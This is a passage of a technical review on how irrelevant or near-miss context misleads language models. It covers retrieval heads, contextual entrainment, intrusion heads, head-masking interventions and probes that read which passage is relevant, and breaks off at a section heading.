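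*EXCISE* (2026) shows that disabling heads linked to distraction can raise accuracy without making models ignore the distracting text. In medical questions with an added sentence pointing to a wrong option, disabling these heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8%, averaged over four models. When the sentence pointed to the correct option, disabling the same heads lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%, because the models were avoiding whichever option the sentence favoured. Blocking all attention to the sentence gave 64.4% and 65.0% in the two cases, close to the accuracy without the sentence, as expected if the models were ignoring it.

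### Evidence from competing passages

Most evidence about retrieval heads comes from tests that place one relevant fact in unrelated text. Few if any published experiments have patched these heads when the prompt contains two passages that almost match the question, so this explanation of the Harlow error is still largely an extrapolation.

Jin and colleagues came close when they gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false statement about the same capital. The model chose the true one 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention as before showed that the model copied the answer from the true statement and no longer extracted it from memory through the country's name. Its training presumably helped it choose between the statements, but would not help it with an invented bridge.

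*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models count several needles. Disabling retrieval heads changed the count by 54.5% in a Qwen model and 24.7% in a Gemma model, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads. Retrieval heads can evidently collect information from several places at once. But every needle was part of the answer, so the heads never had to select one and ignore the others.

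*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) does include competing answers, adding a sentence with a wrong final number after a correct worked solution. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct copied the wrong number in 87% of trials. The number's position seems to matter a great deal, but the added sentence is presented as an answer to the question, unlike a near miss.

The most useful design may come from research on reducing computation. A system can save time by reusing the keys and values that a model computed for a passage in an earlier prompt, but this can introduce errors. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) replaces the reused vectors with freshly computed ones, either for the passage with the answer or for the distractors. On a test about software documentation, 45% to 91% of the wrong answers named an item from a distractor when the distractors were similar or randomly chosen documents. Replacing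 one passage's vectors at a time can help show whether the error comes from the passage with the answer or from the distractors. But the method replaces them in every head, so it can't identify which heads copied the wrong item.

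## Why does a word become more likely merely by appearing in the context?

A retrieval head copies words that match the question. Niu and colleagues found a cruder effect, which they call contextual entrainment. A model raises a word's logit merely because the word appeared earlier in the prompt. In the Harlow prompt, the pottery sentence would make "glaze" a more likely answer, though still a very unlikely one.

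The test prompts came from LRE, a collection of more than 10,000 facts sorted into 47 relations, such as countries and their capitals. The prompts covered 15 of these relations. Each one put a short context before an unfinished statement, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the correct answer is "orange".

| Condition | Context | Word from the context that they tracked |
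|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

They then compared the logits with and without the context in five models. Each cell below gives the average change for the tracked word, then for the correct answer.

| Model | Related | Irrelevant | Random |
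|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.08 / +0.75 | +4.92 / −1.23 | +4.01 / −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +3.43 / +1.88 | +4.58 / +0.11 | +4.33 / −0.95 |
| Llama-2-13B | +3.63 / +0.84 | +3.84 / −0.72 | +3.91 / −1.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | +4.10 / +1.19 | +3.05 / −1.06 | +1.89 / −2.18 |
| GPT-2 XL | +3.23 / +0.96 | +4.59 / −0.11 | +1.44 / −0.37 |

The tracked word became more likely in every case. In the irrelevant and random conditions, its average probability rose roughly 10 to 100 times, but from a very low base. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word's probability rose from 0.0003 to 0.0035, so entrainment alone would seldom make it the answer.

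A related word is more likely to displace the correct answer than a random one because its logit starts much higher, though context raises both by about the same amount. In Llama-3.1-8B, related words had an average logit of 8.94 without context, compared with 3.19 for random words. Context raised the related words' average to 13.02, within 4.5 of the correct answer's logit. In the Harlow question, "1954" also starts higher than "glaze" because it is a year.

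False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment doesn't require meaning, since it occurs with random words, but that meaning affects its size. Their experiments don't show why a model copies a word more readily from a false statement than from a true one.

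In these tests the context didn't contain the correct answer, so the model had to supply it from memory. The Harlow prompt contains both years, so entrainment should make both more likely. Entrainment can help explain why 1954 becomes a serious candidate, but not why the model would rank it above 1931.

### Copying without a cue

Entrainment resembles induction, a form of copying that researchers had already traced to particular attention heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, induction makes B more likely as the next token. This happens even with nonsense, so after "Category 40 ids node struction … Category 40 ids node", a model predicts "struction".

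Induction works only when the cue, A, is repeated. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Harlow Bridge opened in". The words "opened in" have already appeared before both 1931 and 1954, so induction can support either year, although the longer match "Bridge opened in" favours 1931. Entrainment does not require a repeated cue, as with "Promotion", which stood at the start of the prompt with nothing before it for the question to repeat.

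The related condition separates the two effects less cleanly, because the context and the question often share the words just before the answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues removed the earlier cue from their prompts but kept the candidate word, its position and the final cue the same. Copying became weaker but didn't stop. They call the remaining copying "parroting".

They also replaced the value that a head read at one position while holding its attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the replacement word, so this copying happens in the value–output half of the head. Some heads performed both kinds of copying, so induction and entrainment, though separate behaviours, may share a mechanism.

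### Finding the entrainment heads

Testing heads one at a time can miss those that work together or compensate for each other. Niu and colleagues therefore searched for a set of heads whose removal would suppress entrainment. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, far too many to try.

They gave each head an on/off mask, and let gradient descent choose the settings. A plain switch doesn't allow this, because a small change to its setting either does nothing or flips it, and gradient descent needs effects that change smoothly. The Gumbel-sigmoid trick gets around the problem:

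1. Each head gets an adjustable number, and a higher number makes the head more likely to stay on.
2. At every training step, the method adds random noise to this number and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.
3. If the value is above ½, the head stays on. Otherwise its output becomes zero.
4. When the method works out how to adjust the number, it uses the value from before the rounding, which does change smoothly.

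A head whose number is 2, for example, stays on in about 88% of the steps. The model's own weights never change. In outline, the search minimises

(logit of the distracting word − logit of the correct word) + λ × (share of heads removed)

Niu and colleagues set λ to 1, so the second term can never exceed 1, while the first can change by many points. The formula alone therefore does little to keep the set of removed heads small. They also favored a small set by choosing the point in training that best combined a strong effect with few removed heads.

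For country capitals, the search removed 36 heads. On prompts that it hadn't used, the averages were as follows.

| | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | 36 heads removed, no context | 36 heads removed, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct city | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting city | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Gap | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
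| Rank of the distracting city | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

The context added 4.24 to the distracting city's logit in the original model but only 0.14 after the removal. The final gap of 13.20 is wider than the original model's gap without context. One reason is that the context still raised the correct city's logit by 1.72, perhaps because it showed that the answer should be a capital. The removal also widened the gap by 0.86 without context, so part of its effect is unrelated to entrainment.

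The heads may also promote words associated with the prompt, not just copy words from it. When the context claimed that the capital of Germany is Moscow and the question asked for Nigeria's capital, "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth. With the heads removed, they fell to 53rd and 68th. The heads must have helped to promote "Berlin" by association, since it wasn't in the prompt.

### What the removal costs

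Niu and colleagues then tested the model without those 36 heads on other tasks. On ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. Spelling correction and translation from a few examples worsened by at most about 3 percentage points.

The results for factual recall are harder to judge. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top 3 or top 10 predictions, because several answers may be acceptable. But the published top-3 and top-10 scores of the altered model are identical for all 15 relations, which is probably a transcription error. Top-1 accuracy averages 56.0% before the removal and 55.0% after it, but it changed considerably for some relations. Accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell from 72.0% to 54.5%, while accuracy on national languages rose from 37.0% to 60.3%.

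The paper acknowledges that it covers no model larger than 13 billion parameters, uses no standard retrieval dataset and offers no method for preventing distraction in practice. The search is also only partly repeatable. Five further runs on country capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared 32% to 55% of the heads that either had selected. Random choices would give an overlap of 3% to 5%, so the search does find something real.

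### Are the heads specific to one relation?

The search selected a different set of heads for each relation, from 30 for national languages to 110 for products and their makers. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to each relation. If so, reducing distraction this way would require a separate search for every kind of question.

Differences between the sets are weak evidence for this, because two searches on the same relation also produce different sets. A better test is to remove the heads found for one relation and measure the effect on another. When Niu and colleagues removed the country-capital heads, the gap widened for all 14 other relations. The average increase was about half that from removing each relation's own heads, though for countries' largest cities the two increases were almost equal. Some of the difference may be due to set size, since several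 of the other sets contained two or three times as many heads as the country-capital set.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, avoided this problem by removing exactly 80 heads each time. They tested 19 relations in four families: associations such as countries and capitals, attributes such as colour, parts and wholes, and categories such as animals. A typical prompt added the fact "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before "The capital of China is". Of 2,280 test prompts, they kept the 1,722 in which Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer without the added fact and adding the fact cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5.

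They measured recovery, the share of the lost lead that each removal restored, calculated as in the earlier activation-patching example. A recovery of 1 means that the removal restored all of the lost lead.

| 80 heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by searching a mixture of all the relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Found on a mixture of relations from the same family | 1.31 |
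| From the same family's ranking, leaving out the 80 from the full mixture | 0.96 |
| Found on another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
| Found on a relation in a different family | 0.84 |
| Rarely selected by any single-relation search | 0.08 |
| Chosen at random | −0.09 |

Heads found on a relation from a different family still restored 84% of the lost lead, which would be very surprising if each relation had its own circuit. But heads found on the tested relation did considerably better, so the relation does matter. The effect of family is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval (0.003 to 0.236) only just excludes zero.

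On average, a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the 80 from the mixed search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of those 80 heads appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets. This is weaker evidence, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them.

They describe the heads found for a relation as a large shared group plus smaller groups specific to the family and the relation. In a regression over different combinations, removing the shared group improved the lead by 2.9, the family group by 1.0 and the relation group by 1.2. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

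Recoveries above 1 mean that setting heads to zero did more than undo the distraction. In a less disruptive test on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs from the prompt without the distractor. This restored 60% of the lost lead, which is probably a better estimate of how much of the effect these heads account for.

The shared heads were also safer to remove than those found on a single relation. Without any distractor, the original model had the correct answer among its top three predictions 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% after removing the shared heads and an average of 78.5% after removing the single-relation heads. Removing the country-capital heads cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 85.6% to 41.7%. The paper suggests that a search on one relation also picks up heads needed for ordinary recall, while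 a mixed search favours heads whose removal reduces copying across all relations. The shared heads still have some use, since removing them lowered top-10 accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0% when the model had to learn artificial pairings from the prompt.

All these prompts had one-word answers and fixed templates, so it is unknown whether removing the same heads would help with long retrieved passages. In the original dispute, the evidence favours Zheng and Shi. Niu and colleagues were right that the relation affects which heads matter most, but their own transfer results already indicated that a substantial share of the heads is common across relations.

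### Whole sentences

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked whether a model also becomes more likely to repeat an entire sentence from its context. They tested 26 open models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In one prompt, they put "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" They measured how much including this sentence raised its average log-probability per token as a reply.

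In the six models they studied most closely, the average increase was about 2, which makes each token roughly seven times as likely. They also found the effect with statements of opinion from the World Values Survey. But their measure combines entrainment with induction. Once the reply begins with "Paris is part of", it has repeated the cue for "France", so an induction head alone could make the rest of the sentence more likely.

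The added sentences also lowered the models' average accuracy, from 74.1% to 55.9% after a true statement about something else and to 46.5% after a false answer to the question. Copying wrong content can't explain the whole drop, because the accuracy of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B fell from 80.8% to 53.2% when the context was its own earlier answer, and most of those answers were correct. Perhaps the context changed the form of the reply so that it no longer matched the expected text.

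Liu and Chu found entrainment heads with a similar search, which also penalised changes to the model's predictions when there was no context. They called a head shared if the search removed it for at least 8 of 16 relations. Shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the heads in each model.

| Heads removed | Sentence-level entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
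| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Found on the relation being tested | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Removing a relation's own heads almost eliminated entrainment but raised accuracy with context by only 1.4 points, partly because it also damaged ordinary recall. Removing the shared heads cut entrainment by nearly half and raised accuracy more, but accuracy was still 13 points below that of the unaltered model without context, so most of the lost accuracy was not recovered.

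Larger models were less likely to repeat the context sentence in most comparisons. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the effect of model size depends on the kind of context. As models grew from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost to a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

### The fall in the correct answer's logit

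Entrainment raises the logits of words in the context. This can lower the correct answer's probability, because probabilities must sum to one, but it doesn't by itself change the correct answer's logit. For example, if the logit of the correct answer, "1931", stays at 5 while the logit of "1954", a word in the context, rises from 1 to 5, the probability of "1931" falls from 0.98 to 0.5 in a choice between the two.

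But the correct answer's logit did fall in most of the tests with irrelevant or random contexts. Kukreja and colleagues point out that promoting a distractor doesn't explain this fall, and they attribute part of it to another group of heads, which they call intrusion heads.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a lower logit doesn't make a word less likely if every other logit falls by the same amount. Niu and colleagues report that the correct answer did become less likely. When a single random word preceded the question, the correct answer's average probability in Llama-3.1-8B fell by about 0.05, while the random word's rose by only 0.003. Even if all of that gain came from the correct answer, more than nine-tenths of the probability it lost must have gone to words that weren't in the context.

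## How does irrelevant text weaken support for the right answer?

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, a preprint from November 2026, Kukreja and colleagues investigated why the right answer's logit falls. They studied five open base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions.

Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", the prompt from the first section's table, where irrelevant sentences about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin". When they used short irrelevant sentences, they normally picked the most damaging one in their pool for each question. Picking one at random produced a weaker version of the same pattern.

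The table shows averages over many facts, which give a better idea of the size of the effect. Each change is measured relative to the question alone, when the question follows an unrelated fact, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens, or a sentence containing the answer. The lead is the right answer's logit minus that of the strongest competing answer.

| Model | Unrelated fact: logit / lead | Unrelated paragraph: logit / lead | Sentence with the answer: logit |
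|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 / −0.28 | −1.88 / −1.20 | +0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 / −0.11 | −1.57 / −0.73 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 / +0.33 | −0.48 / −0.79 | +0.96 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 / −0.53 | −1.23 / −0.90 | +0.69 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 / −0.32 | −1.72 / −1.26 | +0.68 |

The right answer's lead over its strongest rival matters more than its own logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unrelated fact lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, but the strongest rival's logit fell too, so the lead shrank by only 0.28. That cut the odds favoring the right answer over that rival by about a quarter, while the paragraph cut them by about 70%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the unrelated fact helped the right answer.

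The logit fell as the irrelevant text grew to about 50 tokens, but lengthening the text to as many as 300 tokens lowered it no further. If the cause were simply that more tokens dilute attention, the logit should have kept falling.

### What happens to the subject and the distractor

When the model answers from memory, MLPs in the early layers first add information associated with the subject, "Germany", to the residual stream at that position, and later attention heads read it from there. To test whether irrelevant text disrupts this step, Kukreja and colleagues cancelled the early MLP outputs at the subject and measured how much the right answer's logit fell. It fell by 3.10 to 5.46 when the question stood alone and by 3.05 to 4.60 when an unrelated fact came first. The model therefore still used the information about the subject to nearly the same extent.

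This may not hold when the context makes a false claim about the subject itself. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested models that accept text and images on statements that contradicted known facts about people, buildings and artworks. When they stopped the tokens of a written name from attending to the false statement, the models shifted towards the answer they had learned in training. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers held the MLP outputs at the name to their values from before the attention was blocked. Attention to the false statement evidently suppressed the MLPs' recall of the fact. A claim that Munich is the capital may therefore interfere with recall at "Germany" in a way that a sentence about computers doesn't.

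The MLPs also add associated information to irrelevant words, such as information about computers at the word "Computers". The "parroting" heads described in the previous section then copy content from the prefix, the text before the question, to the last position.

However, copying heads explain little of the right answer's loss of support. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked eight copying heads per model from reading an unrelated fact, the right answer's logit changed by about 0.01 or less in four models and rose by 0.105 in Pythia-6.9B. The relational readers described earlier are also an unlikely cause, because they barely attend to irrelevant text.

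### Restoring writes and blocking reads

Kukreja and colleagues next compared two interventions on the attention heads in the middle third of the layers. The first replaced these heads' entire output at the last position with their output for the question alone. In four of the five models, this reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in the right answer's logit. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reversed none of the drop caused by the irrelevant paragraph, and the unrelated fact had caused no drop.

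In those four models, the same replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence containing the answer, and in Qwen2.5-7B it removed 33%. This is unsurprising, because the replacement discards everything the heads gained from the context, whether useful or not.

The second intervention blocked the heads from attending to the prefix, which raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Restoring the heads' original outputs, however, recovered much of the loss.

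The difference arises because the prefix can change a head's output even if the head never attends to it. The question comes after the prefix, so heads in earlier layers may already have moved information from the prefix into the representations of "capital" and "Germany". A middle-layer head that attends to those words then picks up the altered information. Blocking that head's access to the prefix leaves the representations altered, while restoring its output removes their effect.

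The last position could also have picked up the interference directly in the early layers, but this seems less likely because restoring all the attention and MLP outputs at that position in the first third of the layers never recovered more than 22% of the loss.

A test with images supports the route through the question. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B one relevant image and five irrelevant ones. They found 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly from the relevant image alone but not with all six. They then blocked access to the irrelevant images in the middle layers:

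| Tokens that could not attend to the irrelevant images | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| Last position only | 3% |
| All text tokens | 47% |
| All tokens | 56% |

Most of the interference that this experiment could repair must have passed through text tokens before the last one. Those tokens included instructions as well as the question, so the experiment doesn't show that the question's words alone carried it. Irrelevant images may also interfere differently from irrelevant sentences.

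### Finding the intrusion heads

To find out which heads contributed most to the loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score based on two quantities:

A_h = Σⱼ a_hj

D_h = g_h(question alone) − g_h(irrelevant prefix and question)

Here a_hj is the attention weight from the last position to token j of the irrelevant prefix in head h, so A_h is the head's total attention on the prefix. The term g_h is the head's direct contribution to the gold answer's logit, and D_h is how much this contribution falls when the prefix is present. A head gets a high intrusion score if it attends to the prefix and its contribution to the gold answer's logit falls.

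Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to "Computers are useful" and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Then A_h is 0.4 and D_h is 0.3. The highest-scoring heads also promoted words from the distractor. This was a separate finding, because the score doesn't measure whether a head promotes words like "computers".

In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the 20 highest-scoring heads are in the last third of the layers. None of them is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for country capitals. This doesn't show that the two roles exclude each other, because two unrelated sets of these sizes would have no heads in common about half the time.

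The intrusion heads account for only part of the drop in the right answer's logit. Restoring the writes of the top 20 heads recovered 24% of the drop in Llama-3.1-8B with the unrelated fact and 23% with the paragraph. The figures in Mistral-7B were similar, but recovery reached 93% in GPT-2 XL with the unrelated fact. Restoring 20 random heads never recovered more than 5%.

### Two parts of a head's write

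The output of each head can be split into two parts:

o_h = P_h + U_h

P_h is the part the head reads from the prefix, and U_h is the part it reads from everywhere else, including the question, the first token and the last position. The table shows how an unrelated fact changed the direct support of 20 intrusion heads for the distractor's words and for the right answer. The 20 heads exclude the 40 with the highest retrieval scores.

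| Model | Distractor's words: total change | Part from the prefix | Right answer: total change | Part from the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.29 | +0.15 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.28 | +0.09 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.32 | +2.19 | −0.25 | +0.07 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +2.21 | +1.51 | −0.66 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | +7.08 | +5.22 | −2.95 | −0.04 |

The prefix adds support for its own words, such as "Computers", but directly takes almost none away from the right answer, "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" falls mainly because the heads draw less support for it from the rest of the prompt than they would without the prefix.

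In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest loss of support came from what the heads read at the last position, probably because earlier layers had changed the information there. The heads also gave 0.09 of their attention to the prefix, but this left only slightly less for the question, because 0.08 was taken from the first token, an attention sink that had contributed almost nothing to the right answer. Attention taken from the question may matter more in GPT-2 XL, where the words for the relation ("capital of") lost 0.09 of the heads' attention and accounted for almost half of the lost support.

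It's less clear that the text has to be irrelevant to have this effect. Kukreja and colleagues also compared the irrelevant prefixes with neutral filler of the same length. The irrelevant text still promoted its own words more than the filler did, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared in this comparison. A clear loss remained only in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL, and only with the long paragraph. Much of the weakening in these heads may therefore come from putting any text before the question.

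Content mattered more in the image experiments. Adding five irrelevant images lowered average accuracy across three models by 13.3 percentage points, while black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2 points. But Huynh and colleagues measured accuracy, which can also fall because the irrelevant images promote a wrong answer.

### Why masking changes both parts

Kukreja and colleagues then masked the prefix in the intrusion heads, so that these heads could no longer read it from the last position. Softmax redistributes the blocked attention among the remaining tokens. If a head had given a share a_h of its attention to the prefix, its write becomes U_h / (1 − a_h), and the change is

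−P_h + [a_h / (1 − a_h)] U_h

The first term removes what the head read from the prefix. The second amplifies everything else.

Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the prefix and 0.6 to the rest of the prompt. The prefix adds 0.8 to the logit of "computers", and the rest adds 1.2 to the logit of "Berlin". Masking the prefix multiplies the contribution to "Berlin" by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

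| Change to the head's write | Added to "Berlin" | Added to "computers" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prefix part removed | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Other part amplified | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Both (masking) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

If the head had added 1.5 to "Berlin" without the prefix, masking has raised the value above its original level. Masking enlarges the question's weakened contribution without repairing whatever weakened it. If that contribution had favoured a wrong answer, masking would have amplified the error.

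In the real models, most of the drop in support for the distractor's words came from removing the prefix part, while amplification increased the heads' direct support for the right answer. The effect on the final prediction was often very small. In Llama-3.1-8B, making both changes raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.006 with the unrelated fact but lowered it by 0.022 with the paragraph. The largest gain was 0.277 in GPT-2 XL, which made the right answer about 1.3 times as likely.

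The mask also did little harm when the prefix contained the answer. It lowered the right answer's log-probability by at most 0.024, whereas masking retrieval heads lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189.

### Does the mask improve accuracy?

In a more practical test, Kukreja and colleagues masked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, in each of four models. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, left the main retrieval heads unmasked, and used the same mask on four benchmarks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC add irrelevant information to arithmetic problems, HotpotQA adds Wikipedia paragraphs that don't support the answer, and PubMedQA adds irrelevant medical abstracts.

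The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

| Benchmark | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Oracle patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twenty heads probably recovered less because the larger set included some that also retrieve useful information. When Kukreja and colleagues rescored the heads on each benchmark, at least nine of the top ten were the same as on the factual questions, which supports using one mask for different tasks.

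The oracle patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last position with its value from a run without the distractors. It does this for every token the model generates. This requires a clean copy of the prompt, so the patch can't be used in practice. The patch is applied with only two layers left to run in these models. By then the clean run has nearly finished computing its answer, so a recovery close to 100% is weak evidence of where the interference began.

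The average for the ten-head mask combines very different results. On HotpotQA, the mask made almost no difference with four added paragraphs but helped a lot with eight.

| Model | Accuracy without added paragraphs | Four added: unmasked / masked | Eight added: unmasked / masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% / 44% | 18% / 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 40% / 42% | 24% / 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 50% / 46% | 22% / 52% |
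| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 32% / 36% | 18% / 38% |

All four masked models did better with eight irrelevant paragraphs than with four, which the proposed mechanism doesn't explain. The PubMedQA result is also uncertain, because the ten-head mask recovers 45.3% of the lost accuracy on that benchmark, not 63.3%, when the preprint's appendix compares all three interventions under the same conditions. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average to about 52%. The GSM-IC figure comes from only two models.

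These accuracy gains also don't match the logit changes measured on factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten-head mask raised the right answer's logit by only 0.009 with a short irrelevant prefix and 0.015 with a long one. Masking all of the top twenty heads raised it by about 0.15 in both cases but recovered less accuracy on the benchmarks. Small effects may accumulate as the model writes a longer answer, or the mask may help on these tasks in some other way.

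Liu and Chu found that masking entrainment heads also raised accuracy with distracting context in five of six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. They used different tasks and masked more heads, so the results don't show which kind of head is better to mask.

### How far does this apply to near misses?

Kukreja and colleagues selected the intrusion heads using unrelated text, but they also tried prefixes more closely related to the question, including a different fact about the same country. The heads still attended to the prefix, and the right answer's logit still fell. In the Harlow example, a sentence about who painted the bridge might have the same effect. Passage B, which gives the tunnel's opening date, is a different kind of distractor. Related context of this kind raised the logit of "Berlin", so Passage B may introduce a rival answer without weakening support for the right one.

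The support for 1931 also comes from passage A, not from what the model already knows about Harlow Bridge. Masking the whole context stops the intrusion heads from reading either passage. When Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence and one containing the answer in the same prompt, masking both made the right answer less likely in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Masking only passage B would keep passage A available, but someone would first have to identify passage B as the distractor. Even then, the main retrieval heads would remain unmasked and could still copy 1954.

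HotpotQA provides the best evidence that the method can help in such cases, because its supporting passages are in the prompt and some of the added paragraphs may resemble them. But the published results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether the mask corrected answers copied from a distractor or other errors.

The main tests used base models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no independent group appears to have replicated them yet. Instruction tuning may change which heads to mask. Only six of the ten heads selected in Llama-3.1-8B were also among the ten selected in its instruction-tuned version, and the preprint doesn't include benchmark tests of the ten-head mask on the tuned model.

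*EXCISE* describes a method that looks for the distracting sentence by blocking attention to each sentence in turn and picking the one whose removal most weakens the model's current answer. If the model answers 1954, the method would probably pick the sentence with the tunnel's date. If the model answers 1931, it would probably pick the sentence with the bridge's date, and blocking that sentence would remove the evidence for the right answer. The method therefore also needs a sign of whether a sentence is relevant to decide whether to block it.

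## Do models represent which passage is relevant when they answer from another?

To block a distractor, a system first has to recognise it. The model may already contain a signal that separates the relevant passage from the rest, even when its answer doesn't follow that signal. For example, an attention pattern or an internal vector may still single out passage A when the model answers 1954 from passage B. If so, a remedy would only have to make the model use that signal when it answers.

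Evidence for the hypothesis has to meet three conditions:

- The signal has to be readable in the prompts that the model gets wrong.
- It has to separate passage A from near misses such as passage B, not only from a sentence about pottery.
- Changing the signal has to change the answer in at least some prompts.

The last condition is needed even for a signal that the answer supposedly ignores, because a vector can contain information that no later layer reads. If changing the signal never affects any answer, the signal is a by-product that researchers can detect but the model doesn't use to answer.

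### Reading a position from the last token

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict where in a prompt the relevant item was. Some prompts listed 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the task was to find the identifier paired with a given one. Others contained 30 documents and a question that only one of them answered. At every layer, a probe predicted the relevant item's position from 11 possibilities, using only the residual stream at the last token. The test prompts contained identifiers and documents that were absent from the probes' training data.

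Lu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the best layer found the right item more often than the model gave the right answer, wherever the item was. They called this "know but don't tell". With identifiers, the probe was almost perfect. Gemma-7B showed a similar pattern.

The comparison used overall accuracies, not results for individual prompts, but these still set a minimum on how often the probe was right when the model was wrong. If the probe is right in 90% of prompts and the model in 60%, then in at least 30% of all prompts the probe is right and the model is wrong. With identifiers, the probe hardly ever failed, so the position must have been readable in nearly every prompt the model answered wrongly.

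The identifier test therefore meets the first condition but not the second. Only the right pair contains the identifier in the question, so the model can find it by exact match alone. The model also had to write out a long random string, so some of its errors may have been copying mistakes.

The document test is better for studying near misses because its distractors were on the question's subject but didn't contain the answer. The probe was still more accurate than the model, which implies that the probe was right on some prompts the model got wrong. But the difference was smaller in some cases, and guessing among 11 positions succeeds 9% of the time, so it's harder to say how many of the model's errors came with a signal the probe could read.

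### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A probe with enough weights and training examples may compute the answer from other information in the vector, even if the model never computed it. This is unlikely for the identifiers because a linear probe can't compare two strings. The model must have matched them before the probe read the result.

This is more of a concern for the documents, because the one with the answer may tend to be longer than the others or written in a different style. The last token's representation might then encode which document is unusual, and the probe could learn to pick out that document without using the question. One check is to keep the documents the same but change the question so that a different document becomes relevant. If the probe is detecting relevance, its output should switch to the new document.

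Researchers can also use a control task, training the same kind of probe on labels that should mean nothing to the model. Here, they could train it to report the position of a randomly chosen passage that the question doesn't ask about. If the probe did this nearly as well as it finds the relevant passage, the last token would contain a general index of the passages, and the original result wouldn't show that the model had singled out the right one. Lu and colleagues didn't run such a control.

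A model may also identify the relevant document too late for its remaining layers to use that information. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes for most positions were most accurate around layer 18. Around layer 20, the model's support for the right answer began to depend on the document's position in the list, so later layers could still use the signal. However, with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered less accurately at positions whose probes peaked in later layers. This doesn't establish that the delay caused the errors, because the comparison was across positions, and those in the middle may be harder for several reasons at once.

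### Random passages make the test too easy

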